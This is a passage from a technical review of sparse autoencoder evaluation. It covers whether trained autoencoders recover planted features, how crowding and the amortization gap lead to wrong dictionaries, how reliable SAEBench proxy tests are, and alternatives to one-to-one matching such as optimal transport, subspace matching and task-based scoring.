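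The encoder and decoder matchings can choose the same counterpart for a latent even when the two latents are not very similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). For a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, the two matchings chose the same counterpart for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had encoder and decoder cosine similarities both above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, these figures were 83.5% and 28.9%. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the Hungarian algorithm has to give each latent a partner, and the best available one may be only moderately similar. At 5 million tokens, the average decoder cosine similarity of the matched pairs was 0.454.

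Undertraining may also explain why Borobia and colleagues found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched between seeds, meaning they were mutual nearest neighbors with a cosine of at least 0.7. They attribute the low rate to TopK autoencoders with large dictionaries having many equivalent solutions, but they trained on 1.5 million tokens, less than the smallest amount in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. The strict mutual rule is a less likely explanation, since one-to-one and nearest matching agreed closely elsewhere.

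Random dictionaries are too weak a baseline if the two runs started from the same random values, because latents can then match just by staying near their common starting point. Paulo and Belrose suspect this happened in a 2024 result by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched latents across layers of Gemma 2. The developers of those autoencoders had told Paulo and Belrose that they all used the same seed. The same may be true of Ghosh and colleagues' runs. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents if the runs had started independently. If the runs did share a starting point, some of the 66.6% agreement on counterparts could come from the initial values rather than the data.

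## Do trained autoencoders recover planted features?

A low recovery score may reflect ambiguous data, but an autoencoder can also miss the planted features when the data determine a single dictionary. This happens when the training objective favors a wrong dictionary or when training gets stuck before reaching the right one. Planted features that fire independently, in random directions and with freely varying strengths, avoid most of the ambiguities covered by the uniqueness theorems, so a low score on such data is probably due to the objective or the training.

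### Four architectures on the same data

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses data of this kind. The 3,200 planted features lie in random directions in 100 dimensions, and on average 20 are active at a time. The autoencoders also have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so they are neither too narrow nor too sparse.

When all features fired equally often, a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders did about as badly. (JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.) All three still explained about 67% of the variance. But a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features.

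The TopK result shows that these data contain enough information to find the planted directions, so ambiguity can't explain why the other three failed. The paper suggests that TopK's fixed limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions than BatchTopK's limit, which is averaged over a batch. But a fixed limit isn't always necessary. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) planted 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active at a time, and TopK and BatchTopK each recovered about 85% of them at a stricter threshold of 0.95.

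The 99.9% also refers only to directions. Projecting an input onto one feature's direction picks up a little of the other 20 or so active features, and with 3,200 candidates, many inactive features will look active. By a rough calculation, if an encoder used the true directions and kept the 20 largest values, only about a third of the features it picked would be active.

In a second dataset, firing rates ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. These percentages count rare and common features equally. With this spread of rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Most of the features that TopK missed therefore had almost no effect on its training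 loss.

For real activations, whose true features are unknown, the same paper compares trained autoencoders with versions that are partly random. One version freezes the encoder at its random starting values, another freezes the decoder, and a "soft-frozen" version keeps each decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. On Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.90 for interpretability, 0.72 for classifying concepts with one latent and 0.72 for editing facts. The best partly random versions scored 0.88, 0.69 and 0.73. On the last two tests, full training was better by a statistically significant margin in 41 of 60 comparisons. The soft-frozen version can also move far from its random start, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a latent tilt by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Partly random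 TopK autoencoders also came close to the trained one, and the paper infers that TopK's success on planted data was an artifact of the simple setup. The results don't support that inference, because tests that barely distinguish trained autoencoders from partly random ones can't show whether TopK found the real features.

### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features in their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, depend on each other. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees in which each parent has up to four children. A child fires only when its parent does, and its strength scales with the parent's. Two children of the same parent never fire together. The benchmark also adds weak random correlations across all features. About 34 features fire at a time in a 768-dimensional space.

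The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, so even a perfect MCC would leave 12,288 of the 16,384 features unmatched. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures of this width at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the data poorly. Logistic regression probes, each trained on labels for one feature, reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison is inexact because the probes covered the 4,096 most common features, while the autoencoders' F1 averages over whichever features their latents best match. Still, a linear function and a threshold are enough to detect those common features, so the encoder's simple form doesn't by itself explain the gap.

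Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the architectures and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis, which holds here by construction. The data may also be partly responsible. When a child never fires without its parent, the child's direction isn't fully determined, and when a dictionary is too narrow, mixed latents can give a lower error than pure ones, so a score below 1 on this benchmark can have several causes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard learning clean features with a narrow dictionary as the problem to be solved, which is reasonable if real networks pose the same problem.

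Making feature strengths vary more improved the match between learned and true directions (MCC) for every architecture, but worsened the match between their firings (F1). Varying strengths make it easier to tell which direction belongs to which feature, but they also produce weak firings that are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features.

*Sanity Checks* also reports results on this benchmark for its four architectures, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. With 100 active latents, the averages were 0.83 and 0.49. A dictionary of 4,096 latents could not average 0.83 over 16,384 features, so these dictionaries were presumably much wider than recommended. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK in their own comparison.

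### Matching Pursuit

Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction of the architectures tested on SynthSAEBench. It selects the latent most aligned with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has made $k$ selections. This should help when features overlap, because each subtraction removes some of the interference that would distort the next selection.

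Matching Pursuit had poor MCC and F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to see how crowding affects each architecture. With fewer dimensions, and so more crowded features, the other autoencoders explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more but recovered the features less well. They conclude that it uses chance overlaps between features to reduce the reconstruction error. A more flexible encoder can thus reconstruct inputs well with a wrong dictionary, which reduces the training pressure to correct that dictionary.

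### Good reconstruction with the wrong dictionary

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports an experiment specified in an earlier research agenda. The data have 256 features in random directions in 64 dimensions, each firing on one input in 32 with a strength between 1 and 2. The experimenter can make some pairs of features parent and child. The autoencoders use a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty.

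The experiment was designed to find where autoencoders stop recovering planted features and start merging them, so that one latent combines two features. None of the 200 training runs produced either full recovery or merging. Full recovery required each feature to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and only 0.42% of features across all runs met this standard. The median feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.35 for a random dictionary. The autoencoders nevertheless reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly.

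Parent-child pairs can't explain the failure, since it also occurred when all features were independent. Undertraining probably doesn't explain it either, because doubling the training time at the most promising setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs with a more common optimizer, covering every planned combination of settings, also produced no full recoveries and no merges.

Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, more than any change in the penalty did. The penalty had a larger effect on median cosine similarity, which rose from 0.47 to 0.73 when the penalty increased from 0.0001 to 0.003, and from 0.57 to 0.71 when the width doubled.

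The learned codes were far from sparse. A typical input had about 8 active features when all fired independently, but the autoencoders activated 75 to 123 latents, more than the 64 dimensions of the space. With that many active latents, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data exactly, and the uniqueness theorems no longer guarantee that the planted one is the only solution.

### The amortization gap

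The encoder may explain why these autoencoders learned dense codes. An autoencoder computes every code in one pass with the same fixed weights, while a sparse-coding algorithm searches for the best code for each input separately, usually over many steps. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) studied the loss in accuracy from using a fixed encoder, called the amortization gap.

We can estimate its effect on the 256-feature data when all features are independent. The training loss there is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. The table compares three ways of coding the data at $\lambda = 0.01$, the strongest penalty tested.

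| Dictionary and codes | Error term | Penalty term | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted directions, exact codes | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Planted directions, strengths read in one step | 1.0 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 64 perpendicular axes and their opposites | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The second row is a best case in which the encoder always picks the right features, so its only errors come from other active features distorting the strengths. The third dictionary is unrelated to the planted features, but a ReLU encoder can use it to reconstruct every input exactly, with about 64 latents active. The planted dictionary would be the best of the three with exact codes, but it is the worst with a one-step encoder. Training can therefore end up with a dense, wrong dictionary by minimizing the loss, even if it never gets stuck in a local minimum.

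A stronger penalty might help, because at $\lambda = 0.1$ the dense dictionary would have a loss of about 2.8, and the planted one, read in one step, about 2.2. The study did not test penalties this strong, but the match with the planted features had already begun to worsen at $\lambda = 0.01$.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary limits trained autoencoders. They trained on some combinations of features and tested on new ones. For example, an autoencoder might see features 1 and 2 together in training, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An iterative solver recovered the codes well from the planted dictionary, but it did not close the gap when given an autoencoder's learned dictionary, so they concluded that the dictionary was the bottleneck.

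This rules out replacing the encoder after training as a fix. The encoder may still be part of the problem, though, because the dictionary was trained to work with it. Using the iterative solver during training as well produced better dictionaries at small scale. With a large number of features, this method also failed to learn a good dictionary, so the encoder can't be the only obstacle.

### How crowded are the features?

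The damage from reading features in one step depends on how crowded they are. Suppose $k$ of $N$ features are active, all at similar strength, in $d$ dimensions. Reading along an inactive feature's random direction picks up a spurious value of around $\sqrt{k/d}$ times that strength. The largest of $N$ such values is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2k \ln N}{d}}$$

times the strength. If this exceeds 1, some inactive features regularly look stronger than active ones.

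| Planted data | Features | Dimensions | Active | Largest spurious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 0.42 |
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.49 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.93 |
| *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* | 256 | 64 | 8 | 1.18 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 1.80 |

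This formula ignores hierarchy and differences in frequency, but it roughly matches the results. At least one architecture recovered most of the features in each of the two least crowded datasets, while nearly every architecture failed on the two most crowded. The formula also helps explain why Conjecture's plain ReLU autoencoder succeeded in 2022 while similar ones later failed on data with fewer features.

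TopK recovered almost every direction in the most crowded dataset, so crowding doesn't make recovery impossible. But in the least crowded one, Tang and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered no directions at their threshold. Their average best cosines were 0.21 and 0.24, only slightly above the roughly 0.16 expected from random directions. Poor tuning could be the reason, since JumpReLU performed about as well as BatchTopK for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who adjusted its penalty automatically to reach a chosen L0.

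### Solutions that training cannot leave

Training can also get stuck at a solution that is worse than the planted one even by its own objective. Tang and colleagues analyze this for very sparse data, where inputs with two or more active features are rare enough to ignore. The loss is then approximately

$$\sum_i M_i\, \big\lVert d_i - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, d_i) \big\rVert^2,$$

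where $M_i$ reflects how often feature $i$ fires alone and how strongly. (They leave out the offsets and any L1 penalty.)

This loss is zero whenever the autoencoder reconstructs each feature correctly on its own. If there are more latents than features, many dictionaries can do this. Tang and colleagues give an example where the loss is close to zero but every learned direction is rotated away from the four planted ones. Such solutions need more than one latent to reconstruct a single feature. If only one latent can fire, it has to point along the feature, so setting $k$ correctly removes this ambiguity.

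Their example of a bad stopping point has two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which fire one at a time. Latent 1 fires at strength 1 for both and contributes $(0.5, 0.5)$. Latent 2 never fires. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, for a total loss of 1, whereas the planted dictionary would have a loss of 0.

Changing only latent 1's decoder direction doesn't help, because $(0.5, 0.5)$ is already the best compromise between the two features. Changing only its encoder doesn't help either, as long as the latent still fires for both. Tang and colleagues call this a partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among latents in which at least one latent covers several features.

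Training may escape a partial minimum because it adjusts the encoder and decoder together. In the example, the dead latent prevents this. Latent 1 alone can't bring the loss for two perpendicular features below 1, whatever its encoder and decoder. Reducing the loss further requires latent 2, which never fires and so receives no training signal. The theorem's other partial minima also involve dead latents. The theorem assumes at least as many latents as features and assigns each feature to exactly one latent, so if one latent covers two features, another must have none.

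This suggests that reviving dead latents should help, and many training methods already do this. Tang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 latents and found that restarting dead latents after 5,000 training steps lowered the final loss. This supports their explanation of how training gets stuck, but the experiment had no planted features, so we can't tell whether the revived latents found the right directions. The theory is less relevant to the dense solutions above, where the problem was too many active latents.

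### A guarantee for extremely sparse features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that recovery is guaranteed in the limit of extreme sparsity if the autoencoder uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder and has exactly as many latents as there are features. The planted directions, in any order, are then the only solution that minimizes the reconstruction error. In this limit, almost every input that contains any feature contains only one, so there is no interference.

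The benchmarks above have between 5 and 34 active features per input, far from this limit. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. At most $2d$ such directions fit in $d$ dimensions, so 100 dimensions could hold at most 200 features rather than 3,200, and 768 dimensions could hold at most 1,536 rather than 16,384.

When several features are active, an autoencoder with the correct directions can still recover the wrong strengths. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features lie in a plane. The first is perpendicular to the other two, which point in opposite directions. With strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite features mostly cancel, and the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The autoencoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weak and the third appears inactive.

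Here MCC would be a perfect 1, because all three decoder directions are correct. No encoder could reliably get the strengths right, however well trained, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation. Cui and colleagues count this as failed recovery because they require correct strengths, whereas most of the experiments above score only the directions.

### Do proxy benchmarks track recovery?

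Researchers judge autoencoders trained on real networks with tests that need no list of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of this kind:

- **Sparse probing** measures how well a few latents can classify a concept, such as the language of a text. A newer version, called sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents most associated with gender.
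- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents most important for one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work.
- **Automated interpretation** measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firings from a written description.
- **RAVEL** tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others.

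To check these tests against known features, the author, David Chanin, trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven L0 values each. He added three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one built from the planted features. He then created synthetic versions of the tests, with tasks such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether either of two features is. As a negative control, some tasks used features so rare that a dictionary of 4,096 latents wouldn't be expected to learn them.

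SCR failed this check. When it removed many latents, its scores correlated negatively with the autoencoders' true quality. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores on Gemma-2-2B both fell as training continued. The paper advises against using either test and finds sae-probes the most reliable of the six.

Automated interpretation and RAVEL can't be checked this way because they need real text or a real language model, and their relation to true recovery remains unknown. *Sanity Checks* found little difference between trained and partly random autoencoders on these two tests, among others. The audit also measures "true quality" with MCC and F1, which assume that each latent should correspond to one feature.

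Random variation is another problem. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to indicate a real difference. For one-latent probing with the original five datasets, they must differ by 0.035. In *Sanity Checks*, the trained autoencoder and the best partly random one differed by 0.03. That comparison averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the test may still be too imprecise to detect a modest benefit from training. For sae-probes, the required difference was only 0.004.

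The tests were even less useful for comparing similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, three times each, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven reliably distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error was also the steadiest measure during training, but on SynthSAEBench it would rank Matching Pursuit above autoencoders that recovered the planted features much better.

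## What can replace one-to-one matching?

One-to-one matching lowers a dictionary's score for splitting a feature among several latents, even if those latents together do everything a single latent would. Several other rules let a group of latents count as a match for a feature, but the more freely a rule allows this, the more incorrect dictionaries it accepts.

### Transport plans

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the one-to-one assignment with optimal transport, which is like moving piles of earth into holes of the same total volume with the least effort. One pile may fill several holes, and one hole may take earth from several piles. The piles are the latents of one dictionary, and the holes are those of another. On synthetic data, the planted features could replace one of the dictionaries.

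The size of a pile is the latent's energy, meaning the average of its squared strength, $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$. Dividing by the total energy of each dictionary gives weights $a_j$ and $b_k$ that sum to 1. Moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ has the cost

$$c_{jk} = 2\big(1 - \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\big),$$

where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is the activation similarity defined earlier. The cost is 0 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. A plan is a table of non-negative amounts $P_{jk}$ whose rows sum to the $a_j$ and whose columns sum to the $b_k$. The method picks the plan that minimizes

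$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \text{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b).$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the second term, which pulls the plan toward spreading every latent over all the others in proportion to their weights. This term makes the solution unique and easy to compute, but the assignments become slightly less sharp. The fraction of latent $j$ assigned to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

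Suppose four latents in one dictionary divide up the inputs of a single latent in another, and each takes a quarter of that latent's energy. Each part then has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with the original latent. One-to-one matching would pair the original with one part and leave the other three unmatched. The transport plan assigns a quarter of the original to each part, so it accounts for the whole latent.

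In this isolated example, however, the weights alone force that result. With one pile and four equal holes, a quarter of the pile has to go into each hole, even if the four latents are unrelated to the original one. Only the cost shows whether they are related to it. The table gives the cost for several simple cases, without the $\varepsilon$ term.

| Comparison | Similarity with each partner | Fraction sent to each partner | Cost |
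|---|---|---|---|
| Latent split into 2 equal parts | 0.71 | 1/2 | 0.59 |
| Latent split into 4 equal parts | 0.50 | 1/4 | 1.00 |
| Latent split into 100 equal parts | 0.10 | 1/100 | 1.80 |
| Separate colors and shapes against composed latents | 0.71 | 1/2 | 0.59 |
| Two sets of four latents on one circle, 45 degrees apart | 0.49 | 1/2 | 1.02 |
| Latents that never fire together | 0 | – | 2.00 |

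(For the composed latents and the circle, several plans are equally cheap, and a small $\varepsilon$ selects the even one.)

The cost of a perfect split rises as the parts get finer, approaching the cost of a missing feature. Two dictionaries that tile the same circle equally well also have a cost of about 1 if their tiles don't line up. Suvorikova and colleagues also allow costs based on decoder directions. A split into latents that share one direction would then have zero cost, but the score would no longer depend on when the latents fire.

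Composed latents incur exactly the same penalty as a two-way split, but we can distinguish the two by the columns of the plan. A latent produced by splitting gets all its weight from one parent, whereas the composed red-square latent gets half from "red" and half from "square".

For absorption, suppose one dictionary has separate latents for music and jazz. In the other, the music latent does not activate on jazz inputs, and a single "absorbing" latent supplies both directions there. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the first dictionary's music latent's energy that falls on jazz inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the optimal plan sends a fraction $1 - \varphi$ of that latent to the second dictionary's music latent and a fraction $\varphi$ to the absorbing latent, while the first dictionary's jazz latent goes entirely to the absorbing latent. In the absorption toy model described earlier,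 $\varphi$ is 0.2. The plan thus measures how much the absorbing latent has absorbed, which a one-to-one match does not show.

This result assumes that music and jazz fire in a fixed ratio whenever they occur together, that $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, and that only these four latents are included. In a full dictionary, every other latent could also receive some of the weight. The result also depends on the cost. If music and jazz have opposite effects on the network's output, a cost based on those effects can match the jazz latent entirely to the remaining music latent, and the fraction then no longer measures absorption.

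On real dictionaries, the fractions can show a partial correspondence. Suvorikova and colleagues trained several autoencoders with 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for children's stories. Two latents from different runs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. So the second latent apparently covered what the first did and more.

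The total cost is harder to interpret. Across five of these autoencoders, it averaged 1.03 on stories about animals and 1.05 on stories about families, but when $\varepsilon$ is above zero, even comparing a dictionary with itself gives a positive cost. A dictionary can also miss many rare features without changing the total much, because features are weighted by energy. If two features fire equally strongly but one is a thousand times rarer, the rarer one gets a thousandth of the weight.

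### Matching subspaces

A more permissive rule accepts any group of latents that together span the right subspace, regardless of what each latent represents individually. This suits a circle, because any set of latents that spans its plane passes, whichever axes the experimenter listed as the true features.

Gerasimov and colleagues used this idea to study why latents fail to reappear between training runs. In their 96 GPT-2 autoencoders, they called a latent unstable if it had a counterpart in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it had one in at least 95%. About a tenth of the latents were unstable and about half were stable. They then computed each group's effective rank, which counts the dimensions its directions use but gives less weight to those they barely use. In a space of 768 dimensions, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for the unstable latents and about 620 for an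 equal number of stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues then took the main directions of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable latents lay in the span of those directions. It was almost as much as lay in the span of the second run's own main directions. They conclude that the runs often find the same region of the space but divide it differently.

The agreement between runs is more convincing for a few main directions than for several hundred, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. On average, a random direction has $r/n$ of its squared length in an $r$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space. That is 59% for 450 dimensions out of 768, so a large overlap would be unsurprising. For a plane in the same space it is only 0.3%, so a large overlap would be strong evidence that the agreement isn't due to chance.

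Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on known features by planting 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the unrestricted features almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the planted directions poorly, although the learned subspaces agreed between runs more than random ones would. We would expect the features in the plane to be hard to recover, because codes with two active features in the same plane are not unique.

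But the individual features could still be partly recovered. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, added the reconstruction error to that latent's contribution, and grouped the results into clusters. The cluster centers were much closer to the planted directions than the latents had been. The method required knowing how many features lay in the plane, and putting the corrected directions back into the autoencoder did not improve reconstruction. Still, the result shows that the data held information about the individual features that training had not captured, a partial failure that a subspace score would have counted as a success.

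Subspace matching also largely fails to detect composition. In the example of colors and shapes, every composed latent lies in the span of the planted features, and each planted direction has three quarters of its squared length in the span of the composed latents. The rule is uninformative for a whole dictionary, since nearly any dictionary with more latents than dimensions spans the entire space. It is informative only for small groups that the experimenter chose without looking at the answer.

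### Scoring by use

Another approach is to test whether the latents support a task as well as a good dictionary would, even if they divide the activation differently. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Earlier research found that the network uses all three to solve the task.

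From these labels, they built a supervised dictionary. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is then approximately the overall average plus one direction per attribute. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted the Mary direction and added the Anna direction. The edit succeeded if the network predicted the same next word as it did when they inserted the real activation from the sentence with Anna.

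An autoencoder may not have a single latent for Mary, so an algorithm chooses which active latents to remove and which to add from the target sentence, up to a fixed total. It picks the ones that bring the activation closest to the target. The main comparison allowed two changes, the same number as a supervised edit uses. Two recent designs, TopK and gated autoencoders, came close to the supervised dictionary. Plain ReLU autoencoders did markedly worse, and allowing more changes helped them only slightly. Autoencoders with decoders frozen at their random starting values did significantly worse than trained ones, so an autoencoder could still do badly under this flexible rule.

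The successful autoencoders had trained on sentences from the task itself. On a second task with another small language model, Makelov and colleagues used TopK autoencoders trained on general text, and even eight changes did not reproduce the full effect of a supervised edit.

Scoring by use works despite splitting, as long as few of the split latents are active on any one input. It can also work for a circular feature, such as the days of the week, if exchanging a few latents moves the activation from Monday to Tuesday. Its main weakness is that latents can score well when each represents a combination of attributes. Makelov and colleagues point out that about 100,000 latents, one for every combination of the three attributes, would allow a perfect edit by exchanging one latent for another, even though no latent would represent a single attribute.

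To catch this, they measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of latent $i$ is

$$\frac{z_i w_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2},$$

and the weights of all active latents sum to 1. Suppose we want to turn a red square blue. With separate latents, the edit removes "red", which has a weight of 0.5. With composed latents, it removes "red square", which has a weight of 1. Both edits give the right result, but the second also replaces the shape.

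The board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), described earlier, scored latents both singly and in sets. The best chess dictionaries scored 0.85 on reconstruction, which uses sets of latents, but only 0.48 on coverage, which uses single latents. Splitting could explain part of this gap. Suppose four latents each fire only on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on a certain square. Each has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of only 0.4, even though the four together identify the knight perfectly.

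The reconstruction score also rewards composed latents. A latent that fires only when a knight and a pawn are both on particular squares indicates each piece with perfect precision. Makelov and colleagues raise a different concern about such studies, that the properties meaningful to people may not be the ones the network uses in its computation. Their own choice of attributes reduces this risk for a well-studied task, but the experimenter still decides what the latents should represent.

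### When any combination counts

The main objection to permissive scoring is that it can turn into supervised learning. If an experimenter can combine any number of latents and choose their weights freely using labels, a high score may reflect the fit to the labels rather than what the dictionary learned.

An extreme case makes this precise. Take $n$ random encoder directions $v_i$ in an $n$-dimensional space and add their opposites, which gives $2n$ ReLU latents. For each pair,

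$$\text{ReLU}(v_i \cdot x) - \text{ReLU}(-v_i \cdot x) = v_i \cdot x.$$

The $v_i$ span the space, so a weighted sum of these random latents can equal any linear function of the activation, including any linear probe. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, probes detected common features better than the trained autoencoders did. If a rule allowed any combination of latents, 1,536 random latents could match the probes on that benchmark and appear to beat every trained dictionary.

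The same thing happens with directions. Among 4,096 random latents in 768 dimensions, even the best one is far from a given feature. But by a rough calculation, a weighted sum of the eight best-aligned latents has a cosine of about 0.3 with the feature, and a weighted sum of the best hundred reaches the common threshold of 0.7. A weighted sum of 768 latents can match the feature exactly.

Group matching can still be useful, but a high score has to be compared with the score an untrained dictionary would get with the same freedom to group features.

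### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to limit the number of latents. A natural limit is the number the feature should need, which is one for an ordinary feature and about three for a circle. Makelov and colleagues similarly allow two changes, which matches the supervised edit. Another safeguard is to restrict how latents combine. Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction score uses only latents that are precise indicators on their own, and few random latents would pass that test.

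*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether matched latents from different training runs have similar effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The study removes a latent's contribution, separately removes its match's contribution, and compares the two changes in the model's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width.

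Several latents in one run may together represent what a single latent represents in another, so Li also tried matching each latent to a group. One procedure sums at most eight latents, adding them one at a time without adjusting their strengths. The other uses regression to fit a weighted sum of all the latents. Li fitted both on 500 images, scored them on another 500, and kept a further 500 in reserve.

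Testing on separate data reveals combinations that fit only by accident, but it doesn't answer the main objection. The $2n$ random latents above reproduce a probe on new inputs just as well as on old ones, so a random dictionary has to go through the same procedure. In Li's experiments, no matches passed in autoencoders with frozen random decoders, and no pairs passed after Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents. Both results are for single matches. A regression on all latents is a much easier test to pass, so it needs its own random baseline.

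The random dictionary should match the trained one in both width and sparsity. At one DINOv2 layer, Li's random-decoder autoencoders averaged 1,177 active latents per image patch, while the trained ones averaged 552. Karvonen and colleagues' control instead used a network with random weights, which shows that the score depends on what the network has learned. A random dictionary on the trained network would show how much the score depends on what the autoencoder has learned.

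Finally, the experimenter should state in advance which differences will count as equivalent. Li fixed the limit of one quarter and two of the controls before measuring the results, and labeled the analyses added afterward. With planted data, the experimenter also knows which differences the data cannot settle. Order and scale are always arbitrary. If the data include a circle, the choice of axes in its plane is arbitrary too. If jazz never occurs without music, the same is true of the amount of the music direction in the jazz latent. When the data do determine a single dictionary, splitting and composition are not arbitrary in this way, and whether to accept them depends on what the dictionary is for. The same dictionary may be acceptable for editing text but not for listing features.

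### Agreement between training runs

All of these rules need planted features or labels. For real networks, many researchers instead train the autoencoder several times and measure how well the results agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this should be a standard test. They use two versions of MCC, both with absolute cosines. Ground-truth MCC compares a learned dictionary with the planted features, and pairwise MCC compares two learned dictionaries with each other. They reason that if the two scores rise and fall together on planted data, pairwise MCC can serve as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown.

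They tested this with TopK autoencoders on random planted directions that were all equally common.

| Latents | Planted features | Ground-truth MCC | Pairwise MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When there were more latents than planted features, the runs still found the planted features but used the extra latents differently, so agreement between runs was lower than recovery. With too few latents, both agreement and recovery fell. Song and colleagues therefore describe pairwise MCC, which measures agreement between runs, as a practical lower bound on recovery. On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached a pairwise MCC of about 0.80. The average cosine similarity of matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. A language model also judged the descriptions of closely matched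 latents to be much more alike than those of poorly matched ones.

In the smallest experiment, a plain ReLU autoencoder had a ground-truth MCC of 0.63 and a similar pairwise MCC. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the experiment had only 8 dimensions. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in that space would have an MCC of about 0.6, so the two scores may have agreed because both were at chance.

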